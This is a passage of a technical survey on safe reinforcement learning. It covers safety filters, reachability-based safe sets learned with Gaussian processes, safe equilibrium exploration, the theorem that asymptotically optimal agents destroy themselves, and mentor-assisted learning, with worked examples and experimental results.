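The time limit in the probabilistic definition is a further weakness. After $N$ steps, the agent is probably still in the set and can start another $N$ steps, but the tolerated risks accumulate. Safety of 99.9% per step guarantees only about 37% over 1,000 steps, and a 99% guarantee over those steps needs a risk of about one in 100,000 per step. Over an unlimited future, no fixed tolerance above zero guarantees anything, because the guaranteed probability of staying safe falls towards zero. The true risk may be much lower, since a parked car takes no further risk,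 but an agent that keeps exploring may take the full tolerated risk at every step.

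## Which learning methods count as safe under each definition

Krasowski, Thumm and colleagues (2023), in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning*, point out that most safe reinforcement learning methods do not guarantee safety. Whether a method counts as safe depends on the definition of safety and on whether the agent has to be safe while learning. In the table, "in training" means that every policy the agent tries is safe, as safe exploration requires. "At the end" means that only the final policy is safe.

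| Method | Few or no error states | Expected cost within budget | Able to return home | Failure out of reach | Inside an invariant set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward penalties | At the end, with deterministic dynamics and a large enough penalty | At the end, on the same conditions | No | At the end, on the same conditions | At the end, on the same conditions |
| Lagrangian methods | At the end for some algorithms, if an error ends the run and costs have no discount | At the end for some algorithms, with no guarantee for others | Only if the constraint is the chance of returning | At the end, only with a zero budget or a safety value as the constraint | At the end, on the same conditions |
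| Learned risk critics | In training, for each action but not for the whole run, if the critic is accurate | Not in general, because small risks add up | No | In training, only with a proven bound on the critic's error | In training, on the same condition |
| Return-constrained exploration | In training, if errors block the way home or the method also limits danger | Only if the designer adds a budget | In training, with the chosen probability, if the assumptions about the dynamics are right | In training, with high probability, if the method also limits danger | In training, on the same conditions |
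| Shields and other safety filters | In training and at the end, if the model covers the real dynamics | In training and at the end, at any budget | Only if every state in the safe set has a way home | In training and at the end, if the model covers the real dynamics | In training and at the end, on the same condition |

The entries for penalties follow from Massiani and colleagues' result, assuming the agent finds an optimal policy and starts outside the doomed states.

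The last two columns match because an agent that stays out of the backward reachable set forever is inside the maximal safe set. Such an agent also has zero risk and stays within any budget for entering error states. It may still become unable to return to its starting state, as the toy car does as soon as it moves.

Filters do best in the table, but they also assume the most. A filter needs a model of the dynamics and a safe set before the agent takes its first step, while a Lagrangian method needs neither.

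### When the guarantee starts

Wachi and colleagues' survey lists whether each algorithm has a theoretical guarantee of safety during training, after convergence (once the policy has settled), both or neither. Of the 18 algorithms it covers that limit expected cumulative cost and learn by interacting with the environment, 12 have no guarantee, including CPO, PPO-Lagrangian and the PID Lagrangian method. Five are guaranteed to be safe only after convergence, and one, DOPE, is guaranteed to be safe both during training and after convergence. Achiam and colleagues proved a limit on how far CPO can exceed the cost budget, but that limit doesn't keep the agent within the budget.

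By contrast, of the eight listed algorithms that must keep the cost of every step below a fixed limit, seven have a guarantee that covers both training and the final policy. These algorithms also start with more information, and the per-step constraint alone doesn't produce the guarantee. SafeMDP, for example, is given a set of safe states and the state that each action leads to.

Wachi and colleagues also count offline algorithms as safe during training. An offline algorithm learns from a fixed set of recorded data, so the agent can't do any damage while it learns. For three of the five offline algorithms that limit expected cumulative cost, safety during training is the only guarantee, and the policy they produce may be unsafe when somebody first uses it. Any risk in collecting the data also remains.

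This classification covers when a guarantee applies but not how strong it is. SafeMDP is grouped with algorithms for constraints that must hold with probability 1, but its proof holds only with high probability. Brunke and colleagues rank the strength of safety guarantees in three levels. Reward penalties and limits on expected cost are at level I, the weakest. Return-constrained exploration is mostly at level II, where the constraint holds with a stated probability, and a filter with a correct model is at level III, where it always holds. A learned risk critic is meant to provide level II safety, but it reaches only level I without a proof of its accuracy. The probability in level II applies to each step separately, so level II is weaker than a limit on Geibel and Wysotzki's risk, which covers the whole run.

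Surveys classify some methods differently. Wachi and colleagues consider SafeLayer, a 2018 method that corrects each action with a learned model of the constraints, safe both during and after training. Krasowski and colleagues put it among the probabilistic methods, which can miss an unsafe action. In *Learning to explore when mistakes are not allowed*, Pecqueux-Guézénec, Doncieux and Perrin-Gilbert (2025) add that SafeLayer assumes the agent can always avoid a violation within a single step, which is false for the toy car in any doomed state.

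### Names and definitions

*Recovery RL* (2020), by Thananjeyan and colleagues, introduces a method whose name suggests the return definition. The agent has a task policy, which maximises reward and ignores safety, and a recovery policy, which takes over when a violation is likely. Before starting the task, the agent learns from existing data where violations tend to happen.

Recovery RL's recovery policy steers the agent to safety but doesn't have to return it to its starting state, so the method belongs with those that learn a risk critic. Wachi and colleagues classify it among methods that limit expected visits to error states, with no safety guarantee during or after training.

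A takeover rule of this kind also leaves small risks that add up over a run. Recovery RL's results are still good for a robot that can tolerate some mistakes. It traded off violations against successes 2 to 20 times more efficiently than earlier methods in simulation, and 3 times more efficiently on a physical robot.

The phrase "safe exploration" can also be misleading. It appears in the title of the paper that introduced the OPDOP algorithm, but Wachi and colleagues consider OPDOP safe only after convergence.

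In benchmarks, "safe" has an even looser meaning. Under the usual limit of 25, a robot that takes 24 unsafe steps in every episode counts as safe. Under the error-state definition, its risk is 1, the highest possible, and it fails both definitions that require certainty. It might count as safe only under the return definition, if the damage doesn't stop it from returning home.

A perfect test record does not guarantee that a policy is safe. In one of Krasowski and colleagues' tests, an agent trained without a filter had no violations in 30 episodes, but a policy that fails in 5% of episodes would match that record about a fifth of the time.

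### A filter that costs nothing in the long run

Oh and colleagues proved that a safety filter can make an agent safer without making it worse at its task, contrary to what many researchers have assumed. They consider an agent that must avoid error states with probability 1 and has the least restrictive filter, which they call perfect. An action is safe if it is certain to keep the agent in the maximal safe set. When the agent proposes action $a$ in state $s$, the filter executes $\phi(s,a)$, which is $a$ if $a$ is safe and another safe action otherwise. The agent learns as if the filter were part of the environment, from the actions it proposes and what it then observes, so it doesn't need to know whether the filter replaced an action.

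The theorem has three parts:

1. **Safety.** Whatever algorithm the agent uses, it never leaves the maximal safe set during training.
2. **Convergence.** If an algorithm converges on ordinary MDPs with a discount factor and bounded rewards, it also converges with the filter in place.
3. **Optimality.** If a policy's return is within $\varepsilon$ of the best possible return with the filter, then the policy and filter together are within $\varepsilon$ of the best policy that is certain to avoid error states.

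The toy car shows why the third part is true. At $(6,2)$ the filter blocks only acceleration. Suppose it substitutes braking. To the agent, accelerating is then just another way to brake, with the same next state and the same reward. The best of the three filtered actions is exactly as good as the best of the two safe ones. In general, if $Q(s,a)$ is the value of executing action $a$ in state $s$, then

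$$\max_{a}\ Q(s, \phi(s,a)) = \max_{a\ \text{safe}}\ Q(s,a)$$

because the filter's possible outputs are exactly the safe actions. The Bellman equation for the filtered problem is therefore the same as the one for the best safe policy. With a discount factor below 1, this equation has only one solution, so the two problems have the same optimal value in every state.

The theorem compares the filtered agent with the best safe policy, which may get much less reward than the best policy overall. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, gives the example of a car whose path crosses another vehicle's. With only a soft constraint, the car reaches its goal sooner but clips the other vehicle. With a hard guarantee, it slows down, lets the other vehicle pass and arrives later. This delay comes from requiring the guarantee,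 and a perfect filter doesn't add to it.

### Which assumptions real systems break

The assumption that the filter is perfect is the hardest to satisfy, because it requires the exact maximal safe set, which grid solvers can compute only for small systems. A filter that protects a smaller invariant set still keeps the agent safe, but limits its performance to that of the best policy the filter permits. If the filter's model of the dynamics is wrong, the safety guarantee can also fail.

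The maximal safe set must also contain at least one state. If wind gusts can be arbitrarily strong, no state guarantees that a drone will avoid a crash, so the set is empty and the theorem doesn't apply. If the toy car has slippery brakes, its set still contains the stopped states, so the theorem applies, but the best safe policy is to stay parked.

Every training episode has to start inside the maximal safe set. This is easy for a robot that starts at rest, but not for a controller that takes over a skidding car.

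The dynamics must stay the same over time, but in real systems they can change, for example as brakes wear out. The agent and the filter must also have access to the current state. Krasowski and colleagues note that a filter can assess safety only if the sensors are accurate within known limits, so the perception system needs verification too.

Oh and colleagues acknowledge that the convergence result still depends on the learning algorithm's usual requirements, including enough visits to the relevant states. The filter doesn't ensure those visits. It lets the toy car stop one metre from the wall, where the car is safe forever but learns nothing more unless somebody resets it. Avoiding error states therefore doesn't solve the ergodicity problem that Moldovan and Abbeel raised.

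### The Safety Gymnasium experiments

Oh and colleagues tested filtered learning on two tasks with a simulated robot car. In Goal, the car has to reach a fixed point in a walled square with four pillars. In Circle, it has to drive quickly along a circle without crossing the walls around it. The car receives 72 sensor readings in Goal and 40 in Circle, far too many variables for a grid solver, so the researchers used reinforcement learning to train a backup policy and a safety value function. They built two filters from these:

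- The value filter uses the learned safety value to decide whether the agent may act freely.
- The rollout filter is a predictive filter. It permits an action if the backup policy can then bring the simulated car almost to a standstill within 100 steps.

The agents learned with SAC, a standard algorithm, for 100,000 steps in Goal and 150,000 in Circle. With the rollout filter, they had no violations in either task in any of the five training runs. With the value filter, they had some violations because the learned value was approximate, but fewer than with CPO or unfiltered SAC.

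Both filtered agents earned final returns at least as high as the other two. In Goal, CPO earned much less in the same number of steps and caught up only after much longer training. In Circle, the agent with the rollout filter learned faster than the others and finished with the highest return. An unfiltered agent could learn to drive the same way, so the filter can't have raised the best possible return and must have made learning easier. Oh and colleagues suggest that the fastest way around the circle gives an agent a reason to drive towards the walls, and that the filter stops it from wasting time on crashes. In Goal the direct route is often clear, so the filter helped less.

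The count of zero violations covers only the task training. Before that, the backup policy had trained for two million steps in the simulator, 20 times as long as the agent's training in Goal. One backup policy can serve many tasks if the dynamics and error states stay the same, so it doesn't have to be retrained for each one. But the rollout filter also made its predictions with the same simulator that the agent was learning in, which gave it a perfect model that a real car would not have.

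### Replacing, projecting and masking

A filter that blocks an action has to decide what the agent does instead. Krasowski and colleagues compared three approaches:

- **Replacement** substitutes a safe action, either a random one or the choice of a backup controller.
- **Projection** substitutes the safe action closest to the proposed one.
- **Masking** removes unsafe actions before the agent chooses.

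These approaches lead the agent to explore differently. Suppose the toy car is at $(6,2)$, and its policy brakes with probability 0.2, coasts with probability 0.3 and accelerates with probability 0.5. Since accelerating is unsafe, the executed actions have these probabilities:

| Approach | Brake | Coast |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement with a random safe action | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| Replacement with a braking controller | 0.70 | 0.30 |
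| Projection | 0.20 | 0.80 |
| Masking | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Projection always picks the safe action closest to the unsafe one the agent chose, so the agent spends more time near the edge of the safe set. Krasowski and colleagues found that this often left the agent with few safe actions at the next step. Small numerical errors could also leave the projection without a solution, so the method needed a backup controller.

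The researchers tested the approaches on a pendulum that the agent had to balance upright, which has two state variables, and a drone that could move only in a vertical plane, which has six. All the filters used an invariant set that they had computed in advance, allowing for disturbances up to a known size. The comparison covered five learning algorithms with ten training runs each.

None of the filtered agents violated the constraints. Replacement earned the most reward on average and intervened less than projection. The differences were clearer on the drone, but the ranking depended on the learning algorithm. The table shows average test rewards on the drone task for two versions of PPO. Values closer to zero are better, and replacement uses a random safe action.

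| Algorithm | No filter | Replacement | Projection | Masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with continuous actions | −0.86 | −0.39 | −0.31 | −0.43 |
| PPO with discrete actions | −0.11 | −0.13 | −0.34 | −0.25 |

With continuous actions, all three filters helped greatly because the unfiltered agent violated the constraints almost all the time. With discrete actions, the unfiltered agent violated no constraints in the test and slightly outperformed all three filters. So filters don't always improve performance when training is limited.

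Krasowski and colleagues also compared options for what to record when the filter changes the agent's action. The agent can record the action it proposed, as in Oh and colleagues' theorem, or the one the filter executed. Recording the executed action worked poorly for PPO with replacement, lowering the reward from −0.13 to −0.42 with discrete actions. PPO assumes that its data come from its current policy, but replacement actions do not come from that policy.

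The best option on average was to record the proposed action and subtract a small penalty whenever the filter intervened. With action replacement, this raised the reward of continuous PPO from −0.39 to −0.28. The penalty also addresses a common complaint that an agent unaware of the filter keeps proposing unsafe actions and behaves jerkily. With a perfect filter, the penalty doesn't lower the best achievable return, because the agent can avoid it by proposing the safe action itself.

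Overall, the filtered agents learned about as fast as the unfiltered ones or faster, and they performed better early in training. Krasowski and colleagues suggest that this is partly because the filtered agents had fewer actions to try, but that an unfiltered agent can sometimes learn more about the dynamics from its unsafe actions. Both test systems were small, and the researchers' way of representing the safe set would take too much computation for much larger systems.

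### Learning with an imperfect filter

In 2025, Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues tested a filter that was itself a learned estimate. They trained a safety policy in simulation for at least two million steps and then froze it. A second policy learned to reach targets, and the safety policy took over whenever learned critics estimated that the risk was too high. The two tasks were moving a cart while balancing a pole on it and flying a drone.

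The filtered agent made far fewer mistakes than the unfiltered one. Some runs had none, but the worst had 27 on the cart task and 7 on the drone task. On the cart task, the filtered agent reached about 70% of its targets, compared with 98% for the unfiltered one. The filter kept the cart away from targets close to the edge of the track. On the drone task, the success rates were almost the same.

With a strict threshold for taking over, the cart made no mistakes in any run but reached very few targets. Loosening the threshold let it reach more targets but led to many more mistakes. A perfect filter doesn't have this trade-off because it classifies every action correctly as safe or unsafe.

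The results also depended heavily on the safety policy. One of the four safety policies for the cart led to no mistakes in three training runs, while another led to more than 25 in a single run. All the mistakes on the cart task happened while the safety policy was in control, so the system had detected the danger but switched too late. In a typical failure, the critics' estimates diverged sharply just before the mistake. Pecqueux-Guézénec and colleagues take this as a sign that the safety policy had little training in those states.

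## What can be guaranteed while the dynamics are still being learned

A safety filter needs a model of the dynamics, but an agent explores because its model is incomplete. Yang and colleagues consider safe exploration almost impossible without any model. An agent with a rough model can stay where it would be safe even under the worst version of that model, collect data there, and use the data to work out where else it can safely go.

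### What a guarantee needs

Take the continuous version of the car, and suppose that the driver has tested the brakes only at speeds up to 1, where they slow the car at a rate of 1. At higher speeds they might be weaker. To guarantee that a faster car is safe, the driver needs three things:

- **A starting safe set.** At speeds up to 1, the driver knows the stopping distance and can drive safely with enough room.
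- **A bound on the model's error.** The driver has to know how weak the brakes could be at each higher speed.
- **Some continuity.** Tests at low speeds have to limit what can happen at higher ones.

Suppose the strength of the brakes changes by at most 0.5 per unit of speed. Their strength at speed 2 is then at least 0.5, so the car is guaranteed to stop within 2.66 metres. At speed 3 the brakes might not work at all, so no distance is guaranteed to be enough. The driver can therefore try speed 2 with at least 2.66 metres of road ahead. If the brakes still have full strength there, the stopping distance from speed 2 falls to 2 metres, and the brakes must have a strength of at least 0.5 at speed 3. This enlarges the safe set without the driver ever having left it.

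Without the continuity assumption, the brakes could fail completely just above speed 1, and no amount of slow driving would rule this out.

### Error bounds from a Gaussian process

In 2014, Akametalu, Kaynama and colleagues, in *Reachability-Based Safe Learning with Gaussian Processes*, combined this idea with reachability analysis. They write the dynamics as

$$\dot x = f_0(x) + B(x)\,u + w(x)$$

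where the first two terms are the engineers' model and $w(x)$ is everything the model leaves out, such as air drag. The agent learns $w$ as follows:

1. It subtracts the model's prediction from the motion it observes, which gives a noisy measurement of $w$ at the current state.
2. A Gaussian process turns the measurements into an estimate $\mu(x)$ and a standard deviation $\sigma(x)$ for every state. The standard deviation is small near the data and larger further away.
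3. The agent assumes that $w(x)$ lies between $\mu(x) - m\sigma(x)$ and $\mu(x) + m\sigma(x)$. With $m = 2$, this range has a probability of 95.5%, and with $m = 3$, 99.7%.
4. A grid solver computes the safety value function for the worst disturbance within these bounds.
5. The agent acts freely inside the resulting safe set, applies the safest control at its boundary, and returns to the first step with the new data.

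More data narrows the bounds, which usually enlarges the safe set. But the percentages apply to each state separately, so the true disturbance can easily fall outside the bounds at some state. The percentages also depend on the Gaussian process describing $w$ well.

As with Nagumo's condition, the bounds only have to be right on a region's boundary for the region to be safe. This holds for every region in which the safety value is above some non-negative level, so if the bounds are wrong at the edge of the full safe set, a smaller region inside it may still be safe.

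Akametalu and colleagues use this to check the model while the system runs. They calculate a reliability margin, which is 1 when the measured disturbance is in the middle of its predicted range, 0 at the edge and negative outside. For a range from −2 to 2, a measurement of 1.9 gives a margin of 0.05. When the margin falls to a chosen threshold, the agent shrinks its safe set to the states whose safety value is at least that of its current state. The agent stays safe if the predicted ranges are correct everywhere on the boundary of this smaller set or of some larger one around it.

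In a test of the method, a real quadrotor had to stay between 0.5 and 2.8 metres above the ground while following a 60-second flight path that deliberately led it too close to the floor and ceiling. On its first flight it used wide, cautious bounds and stayed within the limits. A Gaussian process trained on the data then produced a larger safe set, which turned out to be too optimistic. Five seconds into the second flight, the quadrotor measured a disturbance near the edge of the predicted range and shrank its safe set. It did this several more times and completed the flight safely. After retraining, the new safe set was between the first two in size.

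In another test, the researchers made the initial bounds ten times narrower, which was far too narrow. Without the online check, the quadrotor hit the ground twice in a row. With the check, it immediately retreated to the state that was safest according to its model and stayed near there until it had computed new bounds. Retreating was the best it could do with a bad model, but the theorem doesn't cover this case because the measured disturbances were already outside the bounds.

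The same six researchers published a further version in 2018, with Jaime Fisac as first author. According to Yang and colleagues, it learns a Hamilton-Jacobi value function with a Gaussian-process model, so that the safety constraint becomes less conservative as data come in. They also describe a 2017 method by Felix Berkenkamp and colleagues that replaces reachability analysis with a Lyapunov function. The method starts from a small region in which stability can be certified with this function. The agent explores there to improve its model and policy, and the certified region grows as the model improves. Stability is a stricter requirement than invariance, so this approach can exclude states from which the agent could stay safe without settling at an equilibrium.

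Computing time is a serious obstacle for the reachability methods. The time to fit a Gaussian process grows with the cube of the number of data points, and the grid solver has to run again whenever the bounds change. In *A Framework for Online Updates to Safe Sets for Uncertain Dynamics*, Shih, Meier and Rai cite a three-day computation for a system with only four state variables. They also object to the assumption that the model's error doesn't depend on the agent's action, which is often false for robot arms.

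Shih and colleagues assume instead that the equations are known except for some parameters, such as the mass of an object that a robot arm is lifting. Before deployment, reinforcement learning trains a safety policy that takes these parameters as an input. During deployment, the robot keeps updating its estimates of them and simulates the safety policy from its current state. It acts freely if the simulations stay far enough from danger, and otherwise follows the safety policy. In simulation, the method worked for a quadrotor with eight state variables and an arm with six, and it avoided obstacles more reliably than a safe set based on fixed estimates. The method is much faster than a grid solver, but it gives no strict guarantee because the learned policy and the simulations only approximate the true safe set.

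### Why a safe set needs continuity to grow

Yang and colleagues study how large the safe set can eventually become in deterministic systems, which none of the methods above determines. The true next state $f(s,a)$ is unknown, but the agent has an uncertain model $F$ that gives a set of possible next states $F(s,a)$ for every state and action. The model is well calibrated if this set always contains the true next state.

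A feasible zone is a set $Z$ of state-action pairs with two properties:

- Every state in $Z$ is in the allowed set.
- For every pair $(s,a)$ in $Z$, each state in $F(s,a)$ also appears in $Z$ with at least one action.

An agent that takes only actions in the zone therefore always has another such action available. When the dynamics are known, the toy car's largest feasible zone includes the state $(6,2)$ paired with braking or coasting, but not with accelerating. The states in this zone are exactly those in the maximal safe set. When the dynamics are uncertain, the zone is usually smaller because every possible next state has to be acceptable.

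Many researchers assume that the dynamics are continuous. Yang and colleagues prove that a feasible zone can't grow without something of this kind:

1. Let $Z$ be the largest feasible zone under the current model $F_1$. Suppose that a better model $F_2$ allows the agent to add some new pairs to it.
2. These pairs weren't acceptable under $F_1$. For at least one of them, $F_1$ must have included a possible next state outside the enlarged zone.
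3. $F_2$ no longer includes that next state. The agent has therefore ruled out an outcome for a pair outside $Z$.
4. But the agent can only collect data inside $Z$. Data from inside the zone must therefore have ruled out an outcome outside it.

The last step requires an assumption that links the dynamics inside the zone to those outside it. Yang and colleagues assume Lipschitz continuity, which means that the next states of two state-action pairs differ by at most $L$ times the distance between the pairs. Other links would also work. If an agent knows the equations of motion except for the value of a mass, it can estimate the mass inside the zone and use it everywhere. An agent could also rely on advice from someone who already knows what lies outside.

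### Exploring to an equilibrium

A larger zone provides more data, which makes the model less uncertain, and a less uncertain model allows a larger zone. Yang and colleagues' algorithm, safe equilibrium exploration (SEE), alternates between finding the largest zone under the current model and finding the least uncertain model possible with data from that zone.

To find the largest zone, SEE computes a value $G(s,a) = \gamma^N$, where $N$ is the number of steps until the agent enters an error state if it acts as safely as possible and everything else goes as badly as possible. If the toy car brakes at $(3,3)$, it crashes after two steps, so $G$ is 0.81 with $\gamma = 0.9$. If the agent can stay safe forever, $G$ is 0. In error states $G$ is 1, and in all others it satisfies

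$$G(s,a) = \gamma \max_{s' \in F(s,a)}\ \min_{a'}\ G(s',a')$$

Repeated updates converge to the right values from any starting point. The largest feasible zone consists of the pairs with $G = 0$. Discounting doesn't move its boundary, because even a very distant failure makes $G$ positive.

Improving the model is harder. Inside the zone, the agent can try every action and replace each set of possible next states with the one it observes. Outside the zone, it can rule out a next state for a state-action pair only if that transition occurs in no possible world. A possible world is a Lipschitz continuous function that assigns every state-action pair $(s,a)$ one next state from $F(s,a)$.

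Comparing transitions two at a time isn't enough to find all impossible outcomes. A next state for one state-action pair may be compatible with a next state for a second pair and with a next state for a third, while the second and third next states are incompatible with each other. Yang and colleagues represent every possible transition as a point in a graph and connect two points if they are compatible. A possible world is then a clique, a group of points that are all connected to one another, with one point for each state-action pair. Deciding whether a graph contains a clique of a given size is NP-hard.

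SEE therefore uses a simpler test, which removes a next state if some other pair has no next state compatible with it. If $L$ is large enough, this test never removes the true next state, so it can't make the agent unsafe. But it may leave impossible outcomes in the model and keep the zone smaller than necessary. The test is still slow, because the number of operations can grow with the cube of the number of pairs times the cube of the largest number of next states per pair. For one of Yang and colleagues' test problems, with 6,355 pairs and up to 13 next states each, this product is more than $10^{14}$.

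Each round can only shrink the sets of possible next states. A feasible zone stays feasible when some outcomes are ruled out, so the zone can only grow. If there are finitely many states and actions, the process must eventually stop at what Yang and colleagues call the equilibrium of safe exploration. At this equilibrium, the zone is the largest that is feasible under the model, and exploring it further cannot reduce the model's uncertainty.

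The zone at the equilibrium can be smaller than the one an agent with perfect knowledge would have. Some safe actions may stay off limits permanently because the agent cannot prove them safe with any data from inside the zone. The true safe set may also consist of separate regions, and an agent that starts exploring in one will usually stay there.

### Results on three control tasks

Yang and colleagues tested SEE on three simulated systems, using grids of whole-number states and actions. The double integrator is an object on a line whose speed the agent controls, like the toy car but able to move in both directions. In the other two systems, the agent has to keep a pendulum's angle and speed within limits, and steer a unicycle moving at constant speed around a rectangular obstacle. For the double integrator and the pendulum, the agent also knew the exact dynamics in a small region around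 the resting point.

The table shows how much of the true largest zone the agent found, with changes to one setting at a time.

| Task | Setting | Rounds | Share of true zone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Double integrator | Default, $L = 1.73$ | 8 | 100% |
| | $L = 1.90$ | 10 | 100% |
| | $L = 2.00$ | 2 | 1.08% |
| | Exact dynamics known only at rest | 1 | 0.04% |
| Pendulum | Default, $L = 3$ | 14 | 52.05% |
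| | $L = 4$ | 1 | 8.55% |
| | Larger known region | 7 | 62.71% |
| Unicycle | Default, $L = 3$ | 10 | 95.78% |

The agent never violated a constraint. This supports the theory but is weak evidence about real systems, because the researchers built the initial models by drawing a ball of possible next states around the true next state. This guaranteed that the models were well calibrated. An engineer who doesn't know the true dynamics would have to get these sets of possible next states from physical knowledge or earlier data.

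The results for $L$ are more worrying. The true value for the double integrator is 1.73. Overestimating it by 16% reduced the explored zone from 100% to about 1%, while underestimating it could make the agent unsafe. Yang and colleagues recommend starting with a high value and lowering it until exploration works, without going below the true value. But someone who doesn't know the true value can't tell when to stop lowering it. Statistical methods can estimate it from recorded data, but the estimate can be too low.

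They also point out that a model can be wrong and still be safe to use. If the true next state is missing from the model's set of possible next states, but the set contains another state that is at least as dangerous, the agent will be cautious enough. This helps with small errors in a pessimistic model, but not with a hazard that nobody thought of.

### Must a curious agent destroy itself?

SEE may never explore some safe actions, so it may miss the best policy. In *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020) study what happens to an agent that must instead learn to act optimally in every computable environment, meaning any environment whose probabilities a computer program can calculate to any accuracy. These environments needn't be Markov or have a finite number of states. The agent gets a reward between 0 and 1 at every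 step and is never reset.

An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if, in every such environment, the value of its policy approaches the best possible value with probability 1. The comparison starts from the agent's current situation, so an agent that has fallen into a pit counts as optimal if no policy could do better from there. This requirement is weak, but Cohen and colleagues show that meeting it dooms the agent.

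Cohen and colleagues' theorem assumes that the true environment contains no "heaven", in which the agent could get close to the maximum reward forever. Under that assumption, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. An event is inaccessible if the agent eventually stops getting recognisable opportunities to cause it with at least some fixed probability. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent will end up either destroyed or incapacitated, their term for being unable to destroy itself.

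The proof shows that such an agent has to try everything, again and again:

1. Suppose the agent keeps getting the opportunity to do something, but does it only five times and then never again.
2. Imagine a second environment that is identical to the real one, except that the sixth attempt leads to the maximum reward forever.
3. Since the agent never makes a sixth attempt, it has the same experiences in both environments and behaves the same way in both.
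4. In the second environment, it keeps passing up the maximum reward. It is therefore not asymptotically optimal there, which contradicts the assumption.

The same argument works for any number of attempts, so the agent must make infinitely many. If each attempt has at least a 1% chance of destroying the agent, its chance of surviving 500 attempts is below 0.7%, and that chance approaches zero as the attempts continue.

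The toy car parked one metre from the wall can always accelerate. In some computable environment, driving into the wall leads to the maximum reward forever, so an asymptotically optimal driver must eventually try it. One of the researchers recalls wondering as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough, a question he never resolved because he didn't test it.

The proof is sound, but the result is less alarming than its title suggests, because it depends on the agent treating every computable environment as possible, however bizarre. A driver who knows that walls are solid doesn't need to test them. The assumptions behind SEE similarly exclude most possible environments before the agent starts.

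"Incapacitated" also covers some harmless outcomes. If a perfect safety filter blocks every action that leads to a crash, a crash is inaccessible and the theorem holds without any damage. Cohen and colleagues admit that the word doesn't suit a chess program that can't destroy itself, but they argue that it suits an advanced agent in the real world, where losing all means of self-destruction entails a great loss of ability. They give the example of mental hospitals, where staff know that patients can harm themselves even with a pen. Such a loss of ability is plausible for a person, but less so for a robot with a good filter. The theorem also has no time limit, so the destruction could happen very far in the future.

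The easiest solution is to give up asymptotic optimality. Cohen and colleagues give an example in which one action always earns 0.5. The other earns nothing until some unknown time and 1 from then on, but there is an even chance that this time never comes. With a discount factor of 0.9, trying the uncertain action once at the start has an expected value of 0.5875, which is better than the certain 0.5. If the agent tries it at step 100 and gets nothing, the probability that it will never earn anything rises to 102/103. Another attempt is then worth at most about 0.455, so an agent that maximises expected reward should stop exploring, even though the action might still earn 1 later.

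### Letting a mentor explore

Another solution is to leave exploration to a mentor who already knows the dangers. Cohen and colleagues propose an agent called Mentee, which either takes the action that looks best or lets the mentor choose. It is more likely to defer when it expects to learn more from the mentor's choice. They prove that its probability of deferring falls to zero and that its performance becomes at least as good as the mentor's.

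In the experiment, agents moved around a grid of 100 squares with rewards and inescapable traps. The mentor knew where the traps were and avoided them, but otherwise moved at random. Over 20 runs, Mentee earned more on average than this mentor and three asymptotically optimal agents, which explored until they fell into traps. Mentee deferred to the mentor in about 7% of steps. Its exploration is as safe as the mentor's actions, but Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that it could still enter a trap when acting on its own if it generalises badly from what it has seen.

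In 2024, Plaut and colleagues studied whether an agent can avoid catastrophe while asking a mentor for help less and less often. In each of $T$ rounds, the agent sees an input, such as a description of its situation, and either acts or asks the mentor. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round. The regret is the mentor's probability of avoiding catastrophe in all $T$ rounds minus the agent's. The goal is for both the regret and the share of rounds in which the agent asks for help to go to zero as $T$ grows.

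The agent can transfer advice between similar situations. If $\mu(x,a)$ is the chance of avoiding catastrophe when taking action $a$ in situation $x$, and $m(x)$ is what the mentor would do there, then

$$\left|\mu(x, m(x)) - \mu(x, m(x'))\right| \le L\,\lVert x - x' \rVert$$

Following advice given in a similar situation $x'$ is therefore almost as safe as asking again. Like Yang and colleagues' continuity assumption, this lets the agent apply what it knows to unfamiliar situations.

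This assumption isn't enough by itself. Plaut and colleagues prove that if the share of rounds in which the agent asks the mentor for help shrinks to zero, its worst-case regret approaches 1, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. Suppose the inputs are random numbers between 0 and 1, and this range is divided into 10,000 equal sections. In each section one of two actions is right, and learning which one doesn't help the agent choose in the other sections. With $L = 1$, a wrong guess causes a catastrophe once in 40,000 times on average. But an agent that asks in only a few sections will guess wrong about half the time. Over a million rounds, its chance of avoiding catastrophe is about four in a million.

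The agent can succeed if the mentor's policy comes from a known class that isn't too complex. In one version of this condition, the class must have finite VC dimension (a standard measure of how many different patterns of decisions it can produce) and the inputs must be "smooth", meaning they can't concentrate too heavily on a few situations.

The algorithm gives each candidate policy a weight, which falls when the policy disagrees with the mentor. It picks a policy according to these weights. If the mentor has recommended that policy's chosen action in a similar enough situation before, the agent takes it. Otherwise the agent asks the mentor. It also occasionally asks at random to update the weights. The weights limit how many mistakes the agent makes, and the similarity check limits how dangerous each one can be.

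For $n$-dimensional inputs, the regret is at most proportional to $T^{-1/(2n+1)} \log T$. The number of questions is at most proportional to $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)} \log T$, which grows more slowly than $T$.

### From avoiding catastrophe to earning reward

An agent that only avoids catastrophe may achieve very little. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to MDPs in which the agent also has to earn reward, some actions are irreversible, and nobody resets the agent. The paper compares the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same starting state.

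This comparison is stricter than asymptotic optimality. Suppose one action leads to heaven and another to hell, both permanent. An agent in hell is asymptotically optimal, because nothing it does there makes any difference, but it loses almost the maximum possible reward by the measure in the 2025 paper.

Here the similarity assumption applies to the transition probabilities. If the agent copies the mentor's action from a similar state, it will land in each next state with nearly the same probability as the mentor. Small differences can add up, but an algorithm that keeps their total small enough will visit much the same states as the mentor and so earn nearly the same reward. Plaut and colleagues prove that both the lost reward and the number of questions grow no faster than about $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$, ignoring logarithmic and constant factors, so both go to zero per step.

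The share of steps on which the agent asks a question depends strongly on the number of dimensions. The table shows this share after a million steps, calculated from each paper's formula, again without logarithms and constant factors.

| Dimensions | 2024 formula | 2025 formula |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 3% |
| 2 | 25% | 10% |
| 10 | 72% | 53% |

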